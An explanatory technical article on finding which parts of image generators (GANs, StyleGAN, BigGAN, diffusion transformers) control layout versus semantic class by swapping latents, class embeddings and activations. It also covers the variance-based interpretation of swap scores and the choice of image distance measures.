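# Finding which parts of an image generator control layout and class by swapping latents and class embeddings

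## What are the parts of an image generator, and what is a swap?

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into a picture. Most generators also take an instruction about what to draw, either a category such as "koala" or a written prompt. The random numbers are called the latents, z, and the instruction is called the conditioning, c. The picture is x = G(z, c), where G is the generator. The same z and c always give the same picture. Changing z while keeping c as "koala" gives another koala, probably in a different position.

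G often has dozens of layers, and designs differ in which layers receive z and c. To learn what each part does, researchers often use a swap. They take one element, such as z or c, from the generation of one picture, use it in generating another, and look at what changes. An animal in the picture may move, or it may turn into a different animal. Which elements they can swap separately depends on the generator's design.

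### Where the latents and the conditioning enter

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, dates from 2014. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Only the generator is used afterwards. To make an image, one draws z from a normal or uniform distribution and passes it to the generator (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). In the convolutional versions that soon followed, the first layer projects z onto a small grid of features, and later layers enlarge the grid until it is an image. A conditional GAN also takes a class label as input. In this design, all of z enters at the first layer, so no part of it is assigned to the coarse or fine stages of the picture. This leaves an experimenter few things to swap: the whole of z, the label,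 or the activations, which are the numbers that a layer passes to the next.

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, moved the latent out of the first layer altogether. Their StyleGAN starts every picture from the same learned grid of numbers. A small side network turns z into a second vector, w, and each of the 18 layers (two for every resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024) has its own learned map from w to a "style". A style consists of one scale and one bias for each feature channel. The layer first normalises the channel, then applies the style:

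output = scale × (input − mean) / standard deviation + bias

The normalisation removes each channel's earlier mean and spread, so each style controls only one convolution before the next style overrides it. An experimenter can therefore give some layers the styles of one picture and the remaining layers those of another, which Karras and his co-authors named style mixing. Every layer also receives its own noise image, which affects details such as the placement of individual hairs. The original StyleGAN has no class input.

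BigGAN, from the same year, does have one. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, split the latent into chunks of 20 numbers. The version that generates 128×128 images has 120 latent numbers, which makes six chunks. The first chunk goes to the layer that makes the initial 4×4 grid, and each of the other five goes to its own block of layers, which doubles the resolution. Each block joins its chunk to the same class embedding, a learned vector of 128 numbers that represents the category. A linear map then turns the joined vector into the gains and biases of that block's normalisation.

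The chunks of z are independent random draws, so replacing one with a chunk from another picture's latent still gives an ordinary latent. All blocks share the same class embedding, so during training the third block never receives "bus" while the rest receive "koala". Swapping the class embedding at a single block is therefore off-distribution, meaning that it creates a combination of internal values that never occurred in training. In BigGAN-deep, a later variant, every block receives the whole latent, so swapping z at a single block is also off-distribution.

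A diffusion model starts from a grid of pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. At each step, the network takes in the current grid, the step number (the timestep) and the conditioning, and estimates the noise in the grid. The sampling procedure then subtracts part of the estimated noise. Shirvani describes two common procedures. DDPM adds a little fresh noise after each step, while deterministic DDIM adds none, so the starting noise is its only random input. An experimenter who uses DDPM has to hold the fresh noise fixed too, or the picture will change for reasons unrelated to the swap.

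Because the conditioning goes in at every step, one can replace the prompt for the first ten steps and restore it afterwards. A span of steps is thus a component in its own right. There is a complication in classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making pictures match their instruction more closely. The network runs twice per step, once with c and once with a "null" embedding that stands for no instruction, and the sampler combines the two estimates:

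(1 + w) × (estimate with c) − w × (estimate without c)

Here w is the guidance strength, unrelated to StyleGAN's w. At any one step, swapping c changes only the estimate made with c, and the formula multiplies that change by 1 + w. The same swap can therefore look weak or strong depending on w, which is set outside the network.

Most current systems run this process on a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained one network to compress and decompress images, and trained a diffusion model to work in the compressed space. In a typical set-up, a 256×256 colour image becomes a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each point. This grid is also called a latent. Unlike the z of a GAN, it is arranged spatially, so its top left corner corresponds to the top left of the image.

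The denoising network of Rombach and colleagues is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between early and late layers. The prompt enters through cross-attention. Each image location has a query vector, and each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) has a key and a value. How well the query matches each key determines that token's weight, and the location receives the weighted sum of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. An attention head is one copy of this operation with its own learned matrices, and a layer usually runs several heads in parallel.

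*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, or DiT. The DiT cuts the noisy grid into patches, treats each patch as a token, and lets all tokens exchange information through self-attention, in which queries, keys and values all come from the image. The largest model has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so an experimenter could replace 448 heads one by one. In the design that worked best, the class embedding is added to the timestep embedding, and the sum sets scales and shifts in every block, much as in BigGAN. Within a block, these are the same for every patch, but the class can still influence where things go because the patches being rescaled differ.

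Text-to-image transformers often use joint attention, which *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) introduced for Stable Diffusion 3. Image tokens and text tokens have separate weights but form a single sequence for the attention operation, so information flows both ways between them. The prompt enters such a model twice, as a sequence of tokens and as one pooled vector that helps set the scales and shifts. If an experimenter replaces only the token sequence, the pooled vector still contains a summary of the old prompt.

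Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe most leading text-to-image systems as diffusion transformers in *i1*. They sort recent diffusion models into three groups: those with cross-attention, those with joint attention and shared weights for text and image tokens, and those with joint attention and separate weights for each. The widely used Flux model contains both kinds of joint-attention block, according to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026). Other generators, outside the diffusion family, are token-based. Many of these represent an image as a sequence of entries from a learned codebook and predict each entry from the previous ones and the label or prompt.

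### Layout and semantic class

An image's semantic class is what it shows, and its layout is how things are arranged. In a picture of a koala clinging to a slanting branch, the class is "koala", and the layout includes the koala's position on the left of the frame, the slant of the branch and the view from the side. Moving the koala to the right changes the layout but not the class. Replacing it with a sloth of the same size on the same branch changes the class and leaves the layout nearly the same.

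Layout and class overlap. Pose belongs to layout, since it concerns where the head and limbs are, but the class limits which poses are possible. A bus, for example, can't cling to a branch as a koala can. Object shape is even harder to assign to either one. Long limbs are part of what makes an animal a sloth, but they also affect its outline, so a swap that changed only the class would still shift some edges.

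### Donors, receivers and hybrids

Suppose that G(z, c) gives the koala and G(z′, c′) gives a school bus on the right of a street. An experimenter can replace one component of the koala's generation with the same component from the bus's generation, leaving everything else unchanged. The koala's generation is called the receiver and the bus's generation the donor. Using the donor's class embedding gives the hybrid G(z, c′), and using its latent gives the hybrid G(z′, c). If G(z, c′) showed a bus on the left and G(z′, c) showed a koala on the right, that would suggest that the latent controls position and the class embedding controls class, at least for this pair.

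In real hybrids, the roles of z and the class embedding c are less cleanly separated. Brock and his co-authors held z fixed in BigGAN while gradually moving c from one category to another. The pose was often the same at both ends, as we would expect if z controlled layout. But whether the image came out in greyscale depended on an interaction between z and c, meaning that the effect can't be attributed to either one alone.

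For an input such as z the experimenter simply types in another value. For something internal, such as the output of an attention head, the swap takes two runs: first run the donor and save the activation, then run the receiver and overwrite its own activation with the saved one. Researchers who study language models call this activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the two runs source and destination, and they stress that a patch can trace only what differs between them. Their example is a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Activations from "The Louvre is in" show which parts deal with the landmark. Activations from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence show which parts deal with the language. For images, the consequence is that a swap of class embeddings between two koalas does nothing at all,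 however heavily the generator depends on the embedding. (The replacement need not come from a donor: zeros and averages are also in use, with consequences of their own.)

In these experiments, a component controls layout if replacing it changes the layout, and likewise for class or any other stated property. Other components may control layout too. The new layout also doesn't have to match the donor's. For example, the koala may move off its branch without appearing where the bus was. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out about patching in general, the result may not hold for kinds of input that the experimenter didn't try.

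### Retraining, probing and attention maps

A swap acts on a trained network whose weights already depend on the part being swapped. In an ablation, researchers remove a part and train the model again, so the network can learn another route for the same information during training. Zeng and colleagues did this with the scales and shifts that carry the timestep and the pooled prompt. One of their joint-attention models lost almost a fifth of its parameters, but its score on DPG-Bench, a test of how well pictures follow detailed prompts, fell only from 87.67 to 87.38. This result doesn't show that the scales and shifts do nothing in a finished model that has them. Similarly, Brock and colleagues found that sending latent chunks to the later blocks improved BigGAN's performance by only about 4%. That figure measures how much the design improves performance, not how much of a given picture the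 later chunks decide.

Probing does not change the model. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on saved activations, for example to predict from one layer whether the koala will end up on the left or the right. If it succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but later layers may not use it. Only an intervention can show that the picture depends on an internal state, and *PatchLens* (2026), which explains these methods to non-experts, distinguishes intervening on a state from reading it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) demonstrates that replacing one site at a time cannot detect certain interactions between sites, so the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is too strong as a general rule when it credits patching with "definitive causal claims".

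Attention maps are not a reliable substitute for a swap, though they are tempting because they come as pictures. For the word "koala", a map shows how much weight each image location gives to that token, and the locations with high weights often form the shape of the animal. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a survey, gives the usual interpretation that the weights determine which aspects of the prompt influence which regions. However, each location receives the weight multiplied by the token's value vector, so a large weight on a token with a small value vector contributes little, and later layers can cancel that contribution.

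Joint attention makes the maps harder to read. *Seg4Diff* (2025) separates four kinds of interaction in joint-attention models: image to image, image to text, text to image, and text to text. After a few layers, the "koala" token also contains information from the image and the other words, so a bright region on its map may reflect that information. To find out whether the picture depends on that information, one has to replace the token and generate the image again.

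## How is a swap experiment run, and what does its score estimate?

If the koala moves when it receives the bus's latent, the latent may control position in general, or this koala and bus may be an unusual pair. One hybrid isn't enough to tell which, so researchers repeat the swap with many receivers and donors. The swap score is the average change.

### The procedure

These steps measure the effect of the latent z. Replacing the class embedding c in step 3, while keeping z, measures the effect of c instead.

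1. Draw z and c for the receiver, and independently draw z′ and c′ for the donor.
2. Generate both pictures, G(z, c) and G(z′, c′). For an internal component, save the value it takes in the donor's run.
3. Replace the receiver's z with z′.
4. Generate the hybrid G(z′, c) with everything else as in the receiver's run, including c, the guidance strength and the sampler noise.
5. Measure the distance between the hybrid and the receiver's picture.
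6. Repeat with new receivers and donors.
7. Average the distances.

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, swapped groups of channels inside image generators. They drew two independent latents and generated a picture from each. Then, at one layer, they replaced the chosen channels in the first run with those from the second and ran the later layers on the mixture. They averaged each pixel's absolute change from the first picture over many pairs to get a heat map called an influence map, then averaged the map over its pixels to get one number for the group.

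When the swap targets an internal component, "everything else" in step 4 excludes the layers after it. Those layers have to recompute from the new value, or the swap wouldn't affect the picture. A researcher can also clamp a later component, which means holding it at the value it had in the receiver's run. This blocks any part of the effect that passes through that component. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* compares recomputing to the total effect in statistics, and clamping to the controlled direct effect. In a diffusion model, the later denoising steps recompute too, since a swap at step 10 changes the grid that enters step 11. Overwriting a layer only at step 10 is therefore a different experiment from overwriting it at every step.

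### Controls

An average distance of, say, 0.3 means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is an unswapped rerun, in which the experimenter generates the receiver's picture twice with the same inputs and noise. The distance between the two pictures should be zero apart from small rounding differences. A larger distance usually means that some source of randomness has not been fixed, and that randomness will inflate the averages. For an internal component, the experimenter can overwrite the activation with its own saved value, which also tests the overwriting code.

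Swapping every latent and class embedding input gives the ceiling, which is the average distance between two unrelated images, G(z, c) and G(z′, c′). Dividing a swap score by the ceiling expresses it as a fraction of that distance.

The remaining control is to swap a random component of equal size. Suppose that swapping 20 particular latent numbers moves the koala. Before calling them position numbers, the experimenter should swap other random sets of 20 to see whether most of them move it just as far. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* shows why a fixed threshold is a poor substitute for this comparison. In 185 runs on language models, the experimenters predicted which interaction would show up much more strongly when they patched two sites together. The ratio was above ten in 171 runs, but random directions could also reach ratios near ten. In 180 runs, the predicted direction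 beat 95% of 200 random directions from the same run.

### The score as a variance

For a distance d, the two scores are

score of z = E[ d(G(z′, c), G(z, c)) ]

score of c = E[ d(G(z, c′), G(z, c)) ]

where E is the average over independent draws of z, z′, c and c′. With squared distance, the score has an exact meaning, which is easiest to see when the output is a single number Y, such as the koala's horizontal position.

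Hold c at one value for the moment. Then Y = G(z, c) and Y′ = G(z′, c) are two independent draws from the same distribution, with some mean m and variance v. Because they are independent, E[Y′Y] = m², so

E[(Y′ − Y)²] = E[Y′²] + E[Y²] − 2E[Y′Y] = 2E[Y²] − 2m² = 2v

The variance v depends on the class, so we can write it as Var(Y | c). Averaging over classes and dividing by two gives

½ E[(G(z′, c) − G(z, c))²] = E[Var(Y | c)]

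The right-hand side is the variance that remains when c is fixed. One could measure it directly by generating hundreds of koala pictures from different latents, computing how much the koalas' positions vary, repeating this for every other class and averaging the results. The swap experiment estimates the same quantity with only two pictures for each draw of c.

This identity comes from variance-based sensitivity analysis, which studies which uncertain inputs most affect a model's output. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) gives a short proof and describes the result as a slight generalisation of earlier formulas, one of which came from Jansen and two co-authors in 1994. *Analysis of variance designs for model output* (Jansen, 1999) calls the remaining variance the "all-effects variance". It allows each input to be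 a group of numbers, and the groups can differ in size, so the identity applies even when z and c differ in length, as they do in BigGAN.

Dividing the remaining variance by the total variance gives the total-effect index:

T(z) = E[Var(Y | c)] / Var(Y)

*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) credits the total-order index T(z) to Homma and Saltelli. Its denominator, Var(Y), comes from the ceiling control. G(z, c) and G(z′, c′) are independent draws from the full distribution of outputs, so half their mean squared difference is Var(Y). The factors of one half in the numerator and denominator cancel, so T(z) is the swap score divided by the ceiling. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) gives the estimator in this form.

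An index of 0 means that z has no effect on Y, alone or in combination with c. An index of 1 means that c has no effect of its own, though it may still change what z does. Any interaction between z and c counts towards both indices, so they can add up to more than 1.

### An example with numbers

Let Y = 3z + c, where z and c are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The receiver has z = 0.5 and c = −1, and the donor has z′ = −1 and c′ = 1.

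| Output | Value | Change from receiver | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, G(z, c) | 0.5 | | |
| Latent swapped, G(z′, c) | −4 | −4.5 | 20.25 |
| Class swapped, G(z, c′) | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Both swapped, G(z′, c′) | −2 | −2.5 | 6.25 |

In this pair, swapping both inputs changes Y less than swapping z alone, because the two changes partly cancel. Over many pairs, the cancellations and reinforcements balance out. The difference z′ − z has mean 0 and variance 2, so swapping z gives an average squared change of 9 × 2 = 18, and swapping c gives 2. Halving these gives scores of 9 and 1. Swapping both gives 20, or 10 when halved, which is the variance of Y. Dividing the scores by this variance gives shares of 0.9 for z and 0.1 for c, which add up to 1 because this function has no interaction between z and c.

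The factor of 3 became 9 because variance grows with the square of an effect. So although z accounts for 90% of the variance, it moves the output three times as far as c, not nine times.

### How many pictures it takes

Each receiver and donor pair yields four pictures, which are enough to compute both scores and the ceiling. Jansen also describes the alternating design, which needs fewer pictures because it changes one input at a time in a chain: G(z₁, c₁), G(z₁, c₂), G(z₂, c₂), G(z₂, c₃) and so on. Every picture except the first and last belongs to two comparisons, one for a change of c and one for a change of z. Neighbouring comparisons are correlated, and the error bars have to account for this. Jansen found that crossed designs, which put every donor latent into every receiver, soon become inefficient. For example, crossing 100 latents with 100 classes gives 10,000 pictures that still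 contain only 100 different latents.

Averaging squared differences is a good way to estimate the index. Sobol′ proved that this estimate of the total-effect variance never has a larger sampling variance than his earlier estimate, which averaged products. Puy and colleagues compared eight formulas while randomly varying the test function, the number of inputs (3 to 100) and the total number of model runs (10 to 1,000), among other settings. Jansen's formula, which averages squared differences, was among the most accurate both for ranking the inputs and for recovering the true values. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) still uses it.

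Small samples can still give unreliable estimates. Jansen compared two designs on the product of two skewed random variables, using 1,024 rows of model runs for each design. The estimated share of variance due to one input, excluding interactions, had a standard deviation between repetitions of 28% to 55% of the estimate. Image distances can also be skewed if most swaps change the image little and a few change nearly everything.

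### From one number to a whole picture

A picture is a list of pixel values, and the squared distance between two pictures is the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. The identity holds for each pixel, so it also holds for the sum, and half the score is the remaining variance summed over all pixels. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs*, define an index for vector outputs in this way, as a sum of partial variances divided by a sum of total variances, so correlations between outputs (here, pixels) don't affect it.

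Researchers often compare pictures by their features instead, which are the numbers that a separate, pretrained network φ computes from each picture. If φ is fixed, φ(G(z, c)) is also a function of z and c, so the derivation still holds with φ(G) in place of G. The derivation also works for one minus the cosine similarity, a common way to compare feature vectors. For vectors scaled to length 1, this equals half the squared distance, so its average equals the remaining variance without halving.

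"Fixed" means that the same φ applies to every picture. Comparing pixels only inside the outline of the receiver's koala breaks this rule, because the outline depends only on the receiver and differs from pair to pair. The result may be a useful measure, but it isn't a squared distance in one common space, so half its average needn't equal a variance.

The choice of φ also affects the shares. Gamboa and colleagues prove that rotating the output space or stretching it equally in all directions leaves their index unchanged. Stretching a single direction does change it. For example, if a generator has two outputs, one equal to z and the other to c, both with variance 1, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5. If φ doubles the first output, its variance becomes 4 and the shares become 0.8 and 0.2, although the generator is the same. A feature network that responds strongly to texture and weakly to position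 would affect a comparison of z with c in a similar way.

### Where the identity fails

The identity needs squared distance. If z and c in the example are normally distributed, the average absolute changes are about 3.39 for z, 1.13 for c and 3.57 for both. Dividing the first two by the third, the ceiling, gives shares of 0.95 and 0.32. These add up to 1.27 even though z and c don't interact, so the excess over 1 could be mistaken for an interaction. Absolute shares also depend on the shape of the distributions. If z and c are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, their variances are still 1, but the absolute shares are 0.86 and 0.29. The squared shares are 0.9 and 0.1 in both cases. The influence maps of Besserve and colleagues use absolute differences, so they show where and how strongly a group of channels acts but don't divide up the variance.

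It also needs independent inputs. Suppose z and c in Y = 3z + c have a correlation of 0.5, and the experimenter still takes z′ from an unrelated donor. The halved score of z is still 9. But c carries some information about z, so the variance that remains once c is known is only 9 × (1 − 0.5²) = 6.75. With a correlation of 1, c would determine Y and the remaining variance would be zero, but the halved score would still be 9.

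The condition holds for z and c in a class-conditional generator, because the experimenter draws them independently, and for BigGAN's separate latent chunks. It usually fails for internal components, because the heads or channels of a layer all depend on the same z and c. It also fails for words in real captions, where "koala" and "eucalyptus" occur together more often than chance predicts. In such cases the score still measures how the replacement changed the pictures, but the experimenter can't read it as a share of the variance.

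With K equally likely classes, an independently drawn donor shares the receiver's class with probability 1/K, and swapping c then does nothing. Many experimenters would discard such pairs as uninformative, but that breaks the independence of donor and receiver and multiplies the score of c by K/(K − 1). This barely changes the score for 1,000 classes but doubles it for two.

### Causal mediation analysis

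Swapping an internal component is also a form of causal mediation analysis, a method for working out how a cause produces its effect. In the standard example, a drug affects patients' recovery directly, but it also gives them headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects their recovery too. The aspirin is the mediator of the drug's indirect effect. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators.

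One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". They divided the model's probability of "he" by its probability of "she" and got 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held a neuron at its "nurse" value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and set the neuron to its "man" value.

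A swap with the "man" sentence as the donor measures the indirect effect. The same three measurements are possible in an image generator. If the koala and the bus share one latent, only the class differs between their runs. Replacing the koala's class embedding with the bus's at the input gives the total effect. Keeping the koala's embedding but replacing layer 10's activation with the one from the bus's run gives the indirect effect through layer 10. Using the bus's embedding while holding layer 10's activation at its value from the koala's run gives the direct effect.

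Vig and his co-authors also repeated the measurement on a network with random weights, a control that would suit image generators too. On 2,873 sentences about professions, the average total effect was about 112 in the trained small version of GPT-2 and 0.117 in the random one, so the effect came from training rather than the architecture.

An experimenter can rerun a network on the same input under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A swap score is therefore an average of effects observed one by one, whereas in medicine no one can observe how the same patient would have fared both with and without a drug. Unlike the usual average treatment effect, the score ignores direction. Besserve and his co-authors took absolute values because the sign of a change may differ from pair to pair. If half the swaps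 moved the koala left and half moved it equally far right, a signed average would be zero.

### Copying a value in or restoring it

Researchers who patch activations in language models often work with a clean run and a corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first is on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. The second is on a corrupted prompt, for example with "The Colosseum" as the landmark. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but restores one component to its clean value. They score the result as

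(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" in that run. A score of 0 means that restoring the component did nothing, and 1 means that it brought the clean behaviour back completely.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted this to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They added random noise to the embedding of a key part of the prompt, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer matched the caption. Then they restored one U-Net layer at a time, at every denoising step, and used a separate image-and-text network to score how well the new picture matched the original caption.

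Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction denoising, and the opposite, putting a corrupted value into a clean run, noising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether its clean value is sufficient to restore it. The procedure at the start of this section resembles noising, except that the donor's value comes from an ordinary picture rather than a damaged one.

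The two directions can give different results. Suppose two attention heads each carry the koala's position, and later layers need only one of them. Replacing either head in the intact run changes nothing, since the other still works, and the experimenter might conclude that neither matters. But restoring either head in the corrupted run brings the position back. If the later layers need both heads, replacing either one disrupts the position, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

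A successful restoration is also weak evidence of where the information originated. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head passes on the word "Nobel", and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains everything the earlier parts contributed. In the extreme case, restoring the final output of an image generator would always restore the picture.

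Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, designed their swaps to show when only the donor's judgement had been transferred. The donor prompt used "true" and "false" as answers, and the receiver prompt used "cat" and "dog". Before the swap, the donor's answer was "true" and the receiver's was "dog". If only the judgement transferred, the model would express it in the receiver's vocabulary and answer "cat", which neither run had produced. In Gemma-7B, swaps at layers 18 to 20 had this result in at least 70% of cases in nearly all settings. Swaps at the early layers mostly left "dog" in place, and swaps at the late layers increasingly changed the answer to "true", copied from the donor. As a baseline, Tao, Chen and Liu also swapped between two prompts that both used "true" and "false".

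One set of pictures is enough to answer both questions about an image generator's inputs. The hybrid G(z′, c) is the receiver with the donor's latent, and also the donor with the receiver's class embedding. Its distance from the receiver's picture measures how much the picture depends on z. Its distance from the donor's picture measures how much of the donor is still missing after copying in z′. With squared distance and independent inputs, that second distance is the swap score of c, T(c). The share of the donor that z′ restores is therefore 1 − T(c), which is the share of the variance due to z alone, without its interactions. For Y = 3z + c this is 0.9, the same as T(z). With an interaction it would be lower than T(z), because copying in the latent can't restore what depends on both inputs.

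## How is a change of layout told apart from a change of class?

A swap score is an average distance between pictures, so its meaning depends on how the experimenter measures distance. Suppose a 100×100-pixel picture shows a pale Labrador on a dark lawn. For simplicity, the dog is a 20×20-pixel square of brightness 0.8, and the lawn has brightness 0.2. One swap moves the dog 10 pixels to the right. Another turns it into a golden retriever in exactly the same pose, with a darker coat of brightness 0.6.

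When the dog moves, 200 pixels change from dog to lawn and 200 from lawn to dog. Each changes by 0.6, so the squared differences add up to 400 × 0.36 = 144. When the breed changes, 400 pixels change by 0.2, so the sum is only 400 × 0.04 = 16. A breed classifier's output, however, changes more in the breed swap than in the layout swap.

| Measure | Dog moved | Breed replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared pixel differences | 144 | 16 |
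| Does the classifier's label change? | No | Yes |
| Overlap between the old and new outlines | 1/3 | 1 |

The pixel distance also doesn't show whether the layout or the class changed. If the new dog were black, with brightness 0, the breed swap would score 256, more than the shift. So a claim about layout needs a measure that responds to layout and not to class, and a claim about class needs the reverse. No measure in common use separates the two perfectly, so the bias of each one matters.

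### Pixel distance, SSIM and LPIPS

Pixel distance compares two pictures location by location and averages the absolute differences (L1) or squared differences (L2). *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, treats a low L1 distance as a sign that an edit preserved the overall structure. A high distance doesn't show that the structure changed, because only the lighting may have changed. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how far something moved. In the example, it reaches 288 when the dog has moved by its own width, and stays there if the dog moves further.

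SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows at matching locations, so it doesn't measure layout alone. *Edge-Aware Image Manipulation via Diffusion Models with a Novel Structure-Preservation Loss* (2026) tested measures on known distortions, some that altered a picture's structure and some that altered only its colour or brightness. SSIM and LPIPS often penalised the colour and brightness changes heavily too.

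LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both pictures through a pretrained network and compares the activations at each location in several layers. Its developers weighted the channels to fit human judgements from a dataset called BAPPS. According to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), BAPPS contains about 484,000 judgements, and in its main task people saw a small reference patch with two distorted versions and chose the more similar one. They didn't judge whether an object had moved or turned into something else. Because LPIPS compares matching locations, a shift in position can raise the score even when the class stays the same.

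Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, moved the distorted patches sideways and counted how often this reversed each measure's ranking of the two patches. A three-pixel shift in a 256-pixel patch reversed the ranking in 10.8% of cases for L2, 13.7% for SSIM and 3.8% for LPIPS. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports a similar contrast on 64-pixel patches, where a three-pixel shift reduced agreement with human choices by 11.1 points for a multi-scale version of SSIM and about 0.3 points for LPIPS.

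These tests suggest that LPIPS is robust when judging which of two patches is closer, but a swap score averages the distances themselves. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) tested the distances in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*. They put six measures on a common scale and found how far a picture had to rotate before each measure passed the level at which people notice a distortion. People noticed a rotation of about 3.6 degrees. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, LPIPS and SSIM passed that level at 0.15 degrees and pixel distance at 0.19. On small pictures of handwritten digits, LPIPS passed it at 3.7 degrees, close to the human value. None of the six measures matched people across all the transformations and datasets.

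### CLIP, DINO and classifiers

CLIP is an image network and a text network trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP similarity between two pictures is the cosine similarity of their vectors. Song, Liu and Shou (2024) argue in *DiffSim* that compressing a picture into one vector favours category over details of appearance. CLIP can also compare a picture with text, so an experimenter can check whether a koala and bus hybrid is closer to "a koala" or "a bus" without a fixed list of classes.

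DINO is an image network trained without labels to give matching outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same photograph. It represents an image by one vector per patch and a global token that summarises the whole image. *RIDGE* (2026) uses a later version, DINOv2, and measures the change between two images as one minus the cosine similarity of their global tokens.

In *Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer*, Tumanyan, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2022) tested what the global token contains by generating new pictures with the same token as a given photograph. Repeated runs gave similar textures and body parts, but the parts could be stretched, deformed or flipped. The global token therefore underweights layout, but it isn't a pure measure of class, since a new coat texture can change it while the breed stays the same.

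Song and his co-authors checked how stable such scores are when a subject moves. They compared the first frame of each dance video with its later frames, and the variance of the similarity was about 0.0010 for CLIP, 0.0036 for LPIPS and 0.0063 for DINOv2. This favours CLIP as a measure that doesn't respond to movement, although a score that varies little between any two pictures would also have a low variance.

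The classifier flip rate is the share of swaps after which the classifier's top label differs from the receiver's. If each label is a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, half the squared distance between two labels is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. By the variance identity, with independent draws, the flip rate from swapping z equals the label variance that remains when c is fixed.

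However, a flip from Labrador to golden retriever counts as much as a flip from Labrador to bus, and the label can flip for no visible reason. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that moving a picture by one pixel changed the top label about 30% of the time. Shifman and Weiss (2024) found in *Lost in Translation* that a realistic one-pixel shift still significantly changed the representation of about 40% of test images in leading newer models, including DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP. An experimenter should therefore measure how often one-pixel shifts of the same pictures flip the label. If these shifts flip 30% of labels and swapping the latent flips 35%, most of the flips from swapping may have nothing to do with class.

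### Self-similarity, outlines, depth and pose

Tumanyan and his co-authors also derived a measure of structure from DINO. They take the key vector of every patch in the last self-attention layer and compute the cosine similarity of every pair:

S_ij = cos(k_i, k_j)

The matrix S records which parts of the picture resemble each other, but not what they look like. If a brown dog turns black, its patches still resemble each other and differ from the grass, so S should change little. If the dog moves, different patches resemble each other. The structure distance is the mean squared difference between the matrices of two pictures. *RIDGE* and *SPECTRA* (2026) both use it, though *SPECTRA* multiplies it by 100, so raw values from different papers may not be comparable.

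This measure still depends partly on class. Tumanyan and his co-authors wanted it to keep the meaning of objects as well as their positions, and their visualisation distinguishes a polar bear's legs from its body even though both have the same white fur. Replacing a koala with a bus in the same place would therefore change S, because the two have different parts. *ReFlex* (2025) also reports that the structure distance often fails after large semantic changes, such as big differences in colour. The structure distance is therefore better suited to swaps between dog breeds than between random classes.

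*SPECTRA* also compares edges. A network draws the outlines in each picture, and CLIP compares the two drawings. This removes colour, but CLIP can probably recognise a dog from its outline, so some class information is likely to remain.

*ReFlex* compares outlines more directly. A segmentation network marks the subject's pixels in each image, and the overlap is the area covered by both masks divided by the area covered by either. Colour and texture matter only if they cause segmentation errors. Shape matters a great deal, so a dachshund and a Great Dane standing on the same spot overlap poorly. The overlap is also zero whenever the dog is completely outside its old outline, however far it moves, so it helps to record the centre and size of each mask as well.

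Depth and pose measures also need separate networks. A depth network estimates how far away each pixel is, and the experimenter compares the two depth maps after matching their scales. The comparison detects changes in viewpoint and background arrangement, which a mask of the subject misses, but the shape of the new object also affects it. A pose network finds points such as the nose and paws, and the experimenter compares their coordinates. This works for two dogs but not for a koala and a bus. For pictures of rooms, the experimenter can compare the corners where walls meet.

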